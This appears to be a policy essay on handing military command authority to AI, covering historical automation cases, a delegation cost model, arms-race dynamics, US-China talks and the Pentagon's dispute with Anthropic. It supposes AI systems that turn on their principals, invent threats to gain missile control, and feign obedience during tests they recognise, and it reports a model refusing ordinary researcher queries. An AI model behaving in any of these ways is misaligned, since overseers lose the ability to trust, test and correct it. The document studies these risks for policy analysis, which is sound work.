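After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended manual operation and said that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". ("Autonomous" here probably means batteries cut off from their headquarters, as the one that shot down the Tornado partly had been.) The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, and the Army changed its training to include such incidents. But Hawley reports that similar errors still turned up in tests of later software. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He would still keep the automatic mode, because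 a mass missile attack could overwhelm crews who insisted on approving every shot.

### When the machine was right

The attack on the Stark also led the US Navy to revise its rules, making clear that captains could fire on an aircraft that showed hostile intent without waiting for it to shoot first. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The captain fired on the airliner about seven minutes after his ship detected it.

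The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. An operator picked up a single military identification signal, possibly from another plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. A second sailor then reported that it was descending towards the ship, although his display would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on without checking his own display, and the captain fired when the airliner was above 13,000 feet.

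Kahn and colleagues write that the Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian plane, which goes further than the investigation did. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft and that people still had to make that judgment. Aegis did have the correct altitude, but the large screens the captain used could not show it in real time.

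American commanders disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been decisive. Crowe doubted this, because the plane had left a military airfield, was flying straight at a ship in combat and had not answered warnings. Both men were judging their own side. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters. He also recommended displays that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist issued a private letter of censure to the air-defence officer, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn.

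Work argues that better automation might have prevented the attack. An AI would have been less likely to misread a climb as a descent. But every other reason Crowe gave for suspicion was true, and an AI that weighed those reasons as he did could still have decided to fire.

### Nuclear weapons

President Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority over a far larger decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that he approved the policy in 1957 and that several senior commanders received instructions under it in 1959. The instructions allowed them to use the weapons in response to an attack if there was no time to get a decision from the president or no way to reach him. The purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from disarming the United States by destroying Washington.

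No test could have shown how a general would behave on such a day. Eisenhower relied on his knowledge of the officers, but still worried that somebody down the chain of command might do something foolish. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Soviet attack and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war alone. Kennedy left the arrangement in place, but from 1962 his administration put locks on nuclear weapons in Europe so that they couldn't be used without a code. Until President Johnson narrowed the instructions in 1968, they provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked. No commander is known to have used the authority.

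The Soviet Union had the same fear and built Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. The fullest accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, and from *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the journalist David Hoffman that draws on Yarynich's testimony. Soviet leaders could activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the General Staff failed, authority passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles.

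Whether the system always needed that crew is less certain. Former Soviet officials interviewed for the Pentagon in the early 1990s contradicted one another. Some described an automatic trigger, and others said their leaders had considered one and rejected it. Yarynich's version is the most detailed, and in it people make the last decision. But the crew would have had almost no information beyond what the system gave them, which leaves them in roughly the position of the officer approving strikes on the AI's evidence. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and outsiders can't check what its crew does now. (The United States and China have at least stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.)

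Stanislav Petrov's case is often cited as proof that a human must be there to say no. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites reported five American missiles. He judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

Rodriguez probably overstates the case in saying that an alarm from Petrov would almost certainly have triggered retaliation. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, has pointed out that Soviet commanders had other sources to consult, including ground radars. The story also rests largely on the memories of Petrov and one of his generals. It is still good evidence for the narrower claim that Petrov had knowledge the satellites' software lacked about how a nuclear war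 would probably start.

It would be hard to give a machine that knowledge or to check whether the machine had it. Scharre describes VRYAN, a Soviet program of the 1980s meant to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. KGB agents were rewarded for sending reports, so they sent bad ones. Even with honest data, nobody could have measured the program's accuracy, because there had been no surprise attacks to compare its predictions with.

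### Drones in Ukraine

Scharre told Rodriguez that most drones at the front in Ukraine still had a human pilot in late 2025. Jamming often breaks the radio link in the last few hundred metres, and a drone that drops low can lose the signal behind a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software then follows its image and steers the drone into the vehicle even if the link fails.

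Kateryna Bondar wrote in a March 2025 study for CSIS that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The figures come from field experience rather than controlled trials, and makers and users have reasons to report success. They also don't measure whether the pilot chose the right target.

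In this arrangement the software decides almost nothing about whom to attack. Software apparently had more authority in the July 2026 strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where it seems to have chosen the specific target. In both cases, nobody can call back a drone that has lost its link.

Armies can also counter jamming without delegation. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable for many kilometres. The pilot stays in control because there is no radio signal to jam. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every mission. But the spread of these drones shows that forces under heavy pressure will sometimes accept these drawbacks to keep a person in control.

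### Would the same conditions hold for a campaign?

In those of these delegations that are easiest to defend, people were too slow or might be cut off, the task was narrow, testers could reproduce it because its physics was well known, and someone could take back control.

| | People too slow or cut off | Narrow task | Testers can reproduce it | Control can return to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
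| Phalanx and Aegis | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Patriot | Yes, against missiles | Yes | The interception, but not the crowded sky | Yes, if the crew understands the mode |
| Eisenhower's commanders | Yes | No | No | Not after launch |
| Perimeter | Yes | Yes | Only the equipment | Not after launch |
| Terminal guidance | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not after the link fails |
| AI running a campaign | Sometimes | No | No | In principle |

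The pattern has predicted refusals as well as approvals. LOCAAS was an American drone designed to search up to 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any it recognised. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in longer or wider searches. The CAPTOR mine, which waited on the seabed and attacked submarines by itself, did enter service, in 1979, because there were no civilians at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were.

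Nuclear weapons are the exception. Eisenhower delegated a broad decision that nobody could test or reverse, because he thought the United States might otherwise be unable to respond at all. A government that believed an enemy was about to destroy its command posts might delegate to an AI for the same reason. However, Eisenhower trusted people he knew, and in the best-documented account of Perimeter, a human crew still had to act.

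An AI running the coastal command's campaign meets few of the conditions. Moving two batteries south takes hours, so a human has time to consider it, although an enemy could cut off the headquarters. The task isn't narrow, and the physics of missiles is little help in predicting what an enemy general will do. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that AI works best with plentiful data, clear goals and a problem that changes slowly, and that war rarely offers any of these. If AI makes war faster, what it has learned may also go out of date sooner.

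The article cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could test the shield's software realistically, because the enemy could change its weapons on the day of battle. He added that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them. A campaign lasting weeks would leave time for repairs, so that part of his argument is weaker against the coastal AI, but somebody would still have to be able to tell that the plan was wrong. The article also treats general AI as science fiction. A superhuman planner might cope with sparse data far better than today's systems do, but testers would be no closer to confirming that it could.

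People could in principle take back control by ordering that the AI's plans be ignored. The Air Force was able to restrict Patriot within days because Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop. If the enemy were still attacking the port, the coastal command would have to replace the AI's plan with one from staff who hadn't planned a battle for months.

The precedents are therefore evidence against a sudden handover of a whole campaign, as in *AI 2027*. Patriot's automatic mode was used in combat seven years after a warning against it, and no armed force has let a machine decide where other units fight. But the precedents support the scenario's account of how trust grows. The Army relied on Patriot despite known faults, after a success whose size is still disputed, and Hawley writes that the operators' role shifted gradually from control to supervision. *Meaning-less Human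 Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, argues that this practice has made a smaller human role in targeting seem acceptable. If that is right, the coastal AI's officers may give up each further piece of authority without feeling that they have broken with precedent.

The older systems also give no evidence about alignment. Aegis and Patriot run on fixed rules that engineers can trace after an accident, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out, whereas the behaviour of trained models is hard to predict in unfamiliar conditions. A Patriot battery can misclassify a plane, but it has no goals that would lead it to resist a crew switching it to manual, so forty years of working off switches are little evidence that a crew could switch off a system that might resist.

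## How speed and rivalry change the decision

No armed force has let a machine decide where its other units fight, but none has yet faced an enemy that did. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that machines control only a narrow part of war today, mainly missile defence. He expects this part to grow over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side fight along a whole front. After a tipping point he calls a "battlefield singularity", people could still change the general instructions but would be too slow to step in.

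The change could reach headquarters too. Armies have squads, companies and battalions largely because nobody can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Software might coordinate 10,000 drones without those layers, and a force that kept them would react more slowly.

Scharre says that senior American officers want humans to stay in the loop, but he doesn't think their preference will decide the outcome, because militaries change according to "what works on the battlefield". Armies adopted tanks, for example, even though cavalry officers weren't enthusiastic about them. Scharre quotes Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators, and their decisions are bad, but they're faster".

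Faster decisions can win even when they are worse. Suppose thirty missiles are heading for the coastal command's port. An officer who approves each shot has time for only ten, and all ten interceptors hit, so twenty missiles get through. A less accurate machine fires at all thirty and hits 21, so nine get through. An enemy that used the machine would therefore have a better defence than a command that relied on the officer.

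### When delegating pays

Suppose a state at war has a 30% chance of defeat if people run its campaign and a 10% chance if an AI does. Let *g* be the fall in its chance of defeat, here 0.2, and *L* the cost of defeat. Let *q* be the chance that the AI turns on its principals or disregards them, and *C* the cost if that happens. Delegating saves the state *g*·*L* on average and costs it *q*·*C*, so it gains by delegating if

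*g*·*L* > *q*·*C*.

With the illustrative values *L* = 100, *C* = 300 and *g* = 0.2, the state should accept any *q* below 6.7%. If it then believes that its rival has delegated, its chance of defeat with people in charge might rise to 80%. If its own AI would lower that to 30%, *g* is 0.5 and the state should accept any *q* below 16.7%. The AI is no safer, but the state should accept two and a half times the risk because refusing to delegate has become more dangerous.

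The answer depends heavily on how much worse a disloyal AI would be than a defeat. If *C* is 10,000, because the AI might kill nearly everyone, even a *g* of 0.5 justifies accepting a *q* of at most 0.5%. A government that thinks nothing could be worse than defeat would set *C* equal to *L* and accept a *q* of up to 50%. Two governments with identical test results could therefore decide differently.

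In practice nobody knows *q*, because large exercises are few and the AI may recognise them. A general who guesses 3% would delegate even against an enemy run by people, while a tester who guesses 20% would refuse even against an enemy run by machines, and neither has the evidence to prove the other wrong. Rivalry most affects people who guess between 6.7% and 16.7%, since they would switch from refusing to delegating if they learned that the enemy had delegated, even though that news is no evidence about their own AI.

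If the estimate of *g* comes from the AI itself, as the warning about China does in *AI 2027*, the warning can also be evidence that the AI is disloyal. Suppose a state puts *q*, the chance that its AI is disloyal, at 5%. A loyal AI reports a grave threat only when one exists, which is a fifth of the time, while a disloyal AI always reports one because it wants control of the missiles. In 1,000 such situations, 50 reports would come from disloyal AIs and 190 from loyal ones. A state that receives a report should raise *q* from 5% to about 21%, which is more than it should accept even if it were certain of the threat.

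If satellites then confirm the threat independently, the report no longer counts against the AI, because a loyal AI would have sent it too. The estimate of *q* falls back to 5%, and the inequality favours delegating. An intelligence service that doesn't depend on the AI could therefore expose an invented threat or give a government a sound reason to delegate that it would otherwise lack.

### Two states with the same choice

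The rival is making the same calculation. Suppose the two states are equally strong. If neither delegates, each has a 30% chance of defeat. The chance is the same if both delegate, because their advantages cancel out. If only one delegates, its chance of defeat is 10% and the other's is 80%. The table shows the first state's expected loss, with *L* and *C* as before.

| *q* | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates | Best reply |
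|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Keep people: 30. Delegate: 19 | Keep people: 80. Delegate: 39 | Delegate, whatever the rival does |
| 10% | Keep people: 30. Delegate: 40 | Keep people: 80. Delegate: 60 | Delegate only if the rival does |
| 20% | Keep people: 30. Delegate: 70 | Keep people: 80. Delegate: 90 | Keep people in charge, whatever the rival does |

At 3%, both states delegate and each expects to lose 39, although each would have expected to lose only 30 if neither had delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Foresight can weaken the dilemma, because a state that delegates alone expects to lose 19 only until its rival copies it. By a rough average over the conflict, going first lowers a state's expected loss only if its head start lasts for more than 45% of the conflict. Software is easy to keep secret, which makes a long head start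 more likely.

At 10%, there are two stable outcomes. Neither state wants to change if both keep people in charge or if both have delegated, though each expects to lose twice as much in the second case. Keeping people in charge when the rival has delegated adds 20 to a state's expected loss, while delegating when the rival hasn't adds 10. A state should therefore delegate once it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival has. A false rumour could be enough to make it delegate, which would give its rival a good reason to delegate too.

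At 20%, neither state should delegate, and an informed government would keep people in charge even if its rival didn't. But at this level a government that underestimates *q* does the most harm to itself, and an AI that disregarded its principals could also attack their neighbours.

### Flash wars

A war could also start while both AIs are following their principals' instructions exactly. Suppose the coastal AI detects unusual flights across the water and switches on its radars. The rival's AI treats the radars as preparation for an attack and starts jamming them. The coastal AI disperses its fighters so a first strike can't destroy them on the ground, and the rival's AI moves missile launchers out of their shelters. Scharre calls a conflict that escalates this way a "flash war".

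If each AI answers every move with one 20% stronger, the moves are about 95 times as strong after 25 answers. At 30 seconds per answer, that takes twelve and a half minutes. Human staffs who took a day over each answer would need almost a month, and a minister might telephone the other side in that time. However, one restrained side can be enough to make the exchange die down. If one AI responds 30% more strongly and the other 30% less, each pair of answers multiplies the strength by 0.91.

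Testers would find it hard to predict whether a crisis would grow, because that depends on both countries' AIs together. Each country can test its own AI, but its rival's is secret. The table also leaves out the risk of a flash war. At a *q* of 10%, matching a rival that has delegated reduces a state's expected loss by 20. If an accidental war is as bad as a defeat, raising the chance of one by 20 percentage points would cancel that benefit.

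Scharre compares war with financial markets, where algorithms trade in milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, the main American share index fell as much as about 9% on the day, much of it within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. Stock exchanges now use circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. These work because an exchange can stop everyone at once. War has no equivalent body that can stop all sides, and Scharre sees no good way to pause the fighting.

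A state could still limit its own system, for example with a rule that only a person can order the first strike across the water. Such a rule adds little risk if the state's missiles can survive an attack, but a great deal if they would be destroyed on the ground. There is also little evidence for flash wars. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios in which AI errors trigger or escalate a war. He wants governments to work out such scenarios "before paying a terrible price".

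### Where an hour matters

The argument from speed is much stronger for intercepting missiles than for planning a campaign. Suppose the coastal command needs six hours to move two batteries south. Human staff take three hours to plan the move and the AI takes one minute, so the batteries arrive after nine hours with the staff's plan or about six with the AI's. If an officer spends an hour reviewing the AI's plan, the batteries arrive after about seven hours. The command still saves about two hours, and a person still makes the decision.

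Faster machines don't always speed up a war, either. Scharre notes that drones seem to have made the front in Ukraine more static, because neither side can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them.

A defender of delegation could reply that a campaign involves thousands of decisions. If the enemy's AI changes its plan every half hour, an officer who takes an hour to review each response will always approve plans for a situation that has already changed. She could avoid this by reviewing only the large decisions, but then the AI would make the small ones, which together might leave the port exposed. Scharre also expects AI adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, where no weapons have to be moved into position. An attack that shuts down the port's fuel pumps might require a response within seconds.

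At the campaign level, militaries would want a superhuman planner mainly because its plans were better, and a better plan is usually still worth using after an officer has spent an hour reviewing it. Speed is therefore a fairly weak reason to remove the officer from campaign decisions. But the hour may not help her if she can't tell whether the plan is good, so keeping her involved doesn't guarantee that she controls those decisions.

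### How far ahead is the rival?

Governments have badly overestimated rivals before. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers able to fire at the United States, fewer than the Americans had.

Buying AI is also different from being able to fight with it. Scharre rejects the phrase "arms race", noting that AI makes up roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He thinks militaries are really competing to work out how to use the technology. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, reports that this view came up often. It quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, as saying that a feast is no use to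 someone whose "jaw is wired shut". China's army faces the same problem. Liao says it has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, but this doesn't mean it has handed those decisions over to AI.

The inequality also assumes that the war has started. In peacetime, an AI that controls missiles can misbehave on any day, but it can prevent a defeat only if a war comes. If the chance of war this year is 2%, a *g* of 0.5 is worth only 1 instead of 50, and the state should accept no more than a 0.33% chance of disloyalty over the year. It would do better to keep the AI in an advisory role and delegate only if fighting began. But officers would then be switching to a new way of fighting on the first day of a war, when a mistake would do the most damage.

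None of this would necessarily reassure a defence ministry. Satellites could eventually count Soviet launchers, but Scharre points out that two countries' swarming software is hard to compare without fighting. That uncertainty could make some governments overconfident and others frightened. At a *q* of 10%, a government that is two-thirds sure its rival hasn't delegated is at the threshold for delegating. Exaggerated reports about a rival can therefore affect the decision even when officials mostly disbelieve them.

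### What machines need from people

Jon Lindsay, the critic of *AI 2027*, doubts that machines will replace commanders on the scale this argument assumes. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he distinguishes substitutes, which replace something, from complements, which a new technology makes more valuable. The car replaced the horse-drawn carriage, but it needed complements such as roads, garages, petrol stations and assembly lines. Computers likewise created work designing programs, repairing faults and training users.

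Lindsay thinks military AI will follow the same pattern. War rarely offers the conditions in which AI works best, so armies that want to use it will need more institutions to support it. At the coastal command, somebody would have to convert readings from old and new radars into one format, identify the enemy's new decoys, and repair the software when the decoys fooled it. Lindsay expects the result to be an unmanageably complex organisation more often than a quick victory, and he is sceptical of predictions that war "at machine speed" is coming soon.

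If he is right, *g* is smaller than enthusiasts claim. Neither an army nor its rival can get the benefit just by switching the AI on, so both have more time than they think. Enemies also adapt. Lindsay accepts that a drone swarm might quickly defeat a company of today's soldiers, but questions whether soldiers would still fight the same way once such swarms existed.

A supporter of delegation could answer that people had to supply these complements because the machines of the time couldn't. An AI that was superhuman only at planning would still need people to clean its data and repair its software, but one that surpassed people at every cognitive task might do that work itself. Lindsay wrote early in the ChatGPT era, and AI systems have since taken over much of the software work that he treats as a human complement.

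People can also become more necessary without keeping authority. The coastal command might employ twice as many people to maintain its AI and still let the AI decide whether to defend the port. Lindsay's theory is therefore a stronger argument against a fast handover than against a gradual one, and it is weakest for the kind of general superhuman system that *AI 2027* describes.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

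An agreement between rivals would have to do different things depending on *q*. At 3%, each state gains by cheating, so the agreement would need reliable inspection. At 10%, each prefers to keep people in charge as long as it believes the other is doing so, and reassurance might be enough. At 20%, both should refuse to delegate even without an agreement, provided they know how dangerous their own systems are. Sharing test methods could help them find out. But sharing techniques that make AI more loyal could give both states a reason to delegate if it lowered *q* from 10% to 3%.

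Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open a US-China government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first round in September as part of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. After the two presidents met in Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, the subjects Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned were uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, which leaves out the delegation of military authority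 to AI.

The channel had no start date when the governments announced it. They had not said which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) ("The US and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents"). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. It would help much less in a twelve-minute flash war, which might be over before officials had worked out what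 to report.

The talks soon reached military AI. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

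This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the commitment is much less definite. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. China's foreign ministry said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments have also yet to decide what counts as a major operation.

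Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. One version requires humans to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the narrower one covers only the launch of major operations. Taken literally, the first would forbid the automatic guns that defend both countries' warships, so he probably meant the second. Under that version, a president could approve a campaign and then let an AI run it for six weeks. The agreement would help prevent flash wars by barring an AI from starting a war by itself, but it would permit most of the authority that a campaign planner could hold.

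Rivalry has not eased. On 20 November, Trump said the United States and China could establish safeguards together, but also said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at an event covered by VOA that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue takes the stage"), and the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

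Even a clear promise would be hard to check. An inspector could visit the coastal command on Tuesday and see that officers approve every launch. The command could then change the setting on Wednesday. A thorough inspection of the software might reveal how to defeat it, so neither army would want to allow one. Inspectors could more easily check physical arrangements, such as launchers that can't fire until two people turn keys. These would slow down an AI that tried to start a campaign, but they wouldn't reveal who had planned it.

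A state can also reduce the pressure to delegate without trusting its rival. It can disperse its missiles, protect its headquarters and lay cables that an enemy can't jam, so that slower human decisions are less of a disadvantage. Suppose its rival has delegated, and these measures cut the state's chance of defeat with humans in charge from 80% to 45%, while its chance of defeat with its own AI in charge stays at 30%. Then *g* falls from 0.5 to 0.15, and the highest *q* it should accept falls from 16.7% to 5%.

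## Why political leaders might grant or withhold authority

A president, minister or party leader would decide whether to hand a campaign to an AI, and that person's interests can differ from the country's. A commander mostly has to think about the fighting, but a leader also has to consider blame, staying in office, whether the armed forces will keep obeying, and the company that makes the system.

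### What a leader stands to lose

With the earlier values for a state (*g* = 0.2, *L* = 100 for a defeat and *C* = 300 for a disloyal AI), the inequality *g*·*L* > *q*·*C* holds when the chance of disloyalty, *q*, is below about 6.7%.

Leaders may put different numbers on their own losses. An elected president who would lose only the next election might put the cost of defeat at 30, and should then accept a risk of no more than 2%. A dictator who expects to die after a defeat can hardly lose more if the AI turns on him. For him *C* is about equal to *L*, so he should accept a risk of up to 20%.

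In *War and Punishment* (2000), a study of how leaders decide to end wars, the political scientist Hein Goemans found that leaders of regimes that were neither democratic nor fully repressive risked exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat, so they had good reason to keep gambling on victory. Germany's leaders did this in the First World War. Giving operational authority to an AI that nobody can verify would be another such gamble.

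Fear of blame can lead a politician to grant authority or withhold it. If an AI running coastal defenses loses a port, the minister can't dismiss it as he would a general, and his opponents will blame him for authorizing its use. But he could blame the supplier or the testers. If he keeps his human planners and loses the port, his opponents will ask why he sent sailors to war with a slower staff. Once allies and rivals have adopted such systems, he will have to justify refusing one rather than adopting one.

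### Washington's push in 2026

In a strategy signed by Hegseth and issued on 9 January, the Department of War (2026) ordered the military to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. The department's chief AI office must rank many of its AI projects by speed and impact each month. Budget officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

The strategy also calls for giving soldiers the newest models within 30 days of public release. In that time, testers could try a model on tens of thousands of radar tracks, but on no more than a few campaign plans.

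The strategy lists testing and certification among possible "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board and is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The Department of War doesn't say whether the board can waive that approval. Directive 3000.09 gives the Deputy Secretary the power to waive it, but the directive isn't a statute, so the board may be able to waive it too.

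The published strategy does not authorize an AI to choose targets or run a campaign by itself. The strategy mainly changes what officials have to justify. For example, anyone who denies the AI office's request for data must explain the refusal within seven days, but there is no similar deadline for explaining why a system went into use too early.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the twelfth combatant command and the first new one since Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. It would build autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. The announcement is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon wants many more drones, but weak evidence that it would let an AI decide where they fight.

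Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. But he also said, according to the news agency AP, that humans must have confidence "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". To meet that condition, an AI would have to be aligned as well as reliable. AP doesn't report what evidence would satisfy him. Tests that the AI couldn't recognise as tests might, but officers can also grow confident after six months of good results, which would be much weaker evidence of what the AI would do with more authority.

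In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the Pentagon's National Defense University, Annett and Giordano see the push for military AI as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority. Their view goes further than Hegseth's language about speed and efficiency, and it fits the strategy's plan to use AI agents in campaign planning.

### The dispute with Anthropic

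US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause.

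Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which implied that Claude was a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions, which implied that Claude was essential.

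Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Yet the Pentagon said it had no plans to do what Anthropic was ruling out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, Hegseth was in no hurry to delegate, and he punished Anthropic to keep a future option open and to decide for himself when to use it.

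The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The law in that case covers sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no sign that Anthropic was one. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

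A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It found that the law in that case, which covers risks from "any person", does not require hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented; she did not think the law treats honest, upfront restrictions as that kind of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

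Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Lin's injunction against the first designation stands, but the second designation still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contracts.

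The court papers are unusually good evidence of what officials feared. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, warned in a memo of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It also did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

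The appeals court still thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. It accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem.

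This is weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat, but it shows that the officials feared the AI would do too little, whereas Bradley's condition concerns an AI that does too much. Leaders who mainly fear refusal will test for obedience, and a misaligned AI that was waiting for more authority would have a strong reason to obey during those tests.

### Can a supplier hold a limit?

Hegseth's side has a good democratic argument. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. A company that can withhold or put conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk, who held no elected office, declined to switch on Starlink satellite coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russia's fleet.

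Michael says Anthropic told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its rules. The coastal command wouldn't have time for such a call with thirty missiles four minutes away. Anthropic says it has never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's limit was also only a promise in a contract, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that the company couldn't enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

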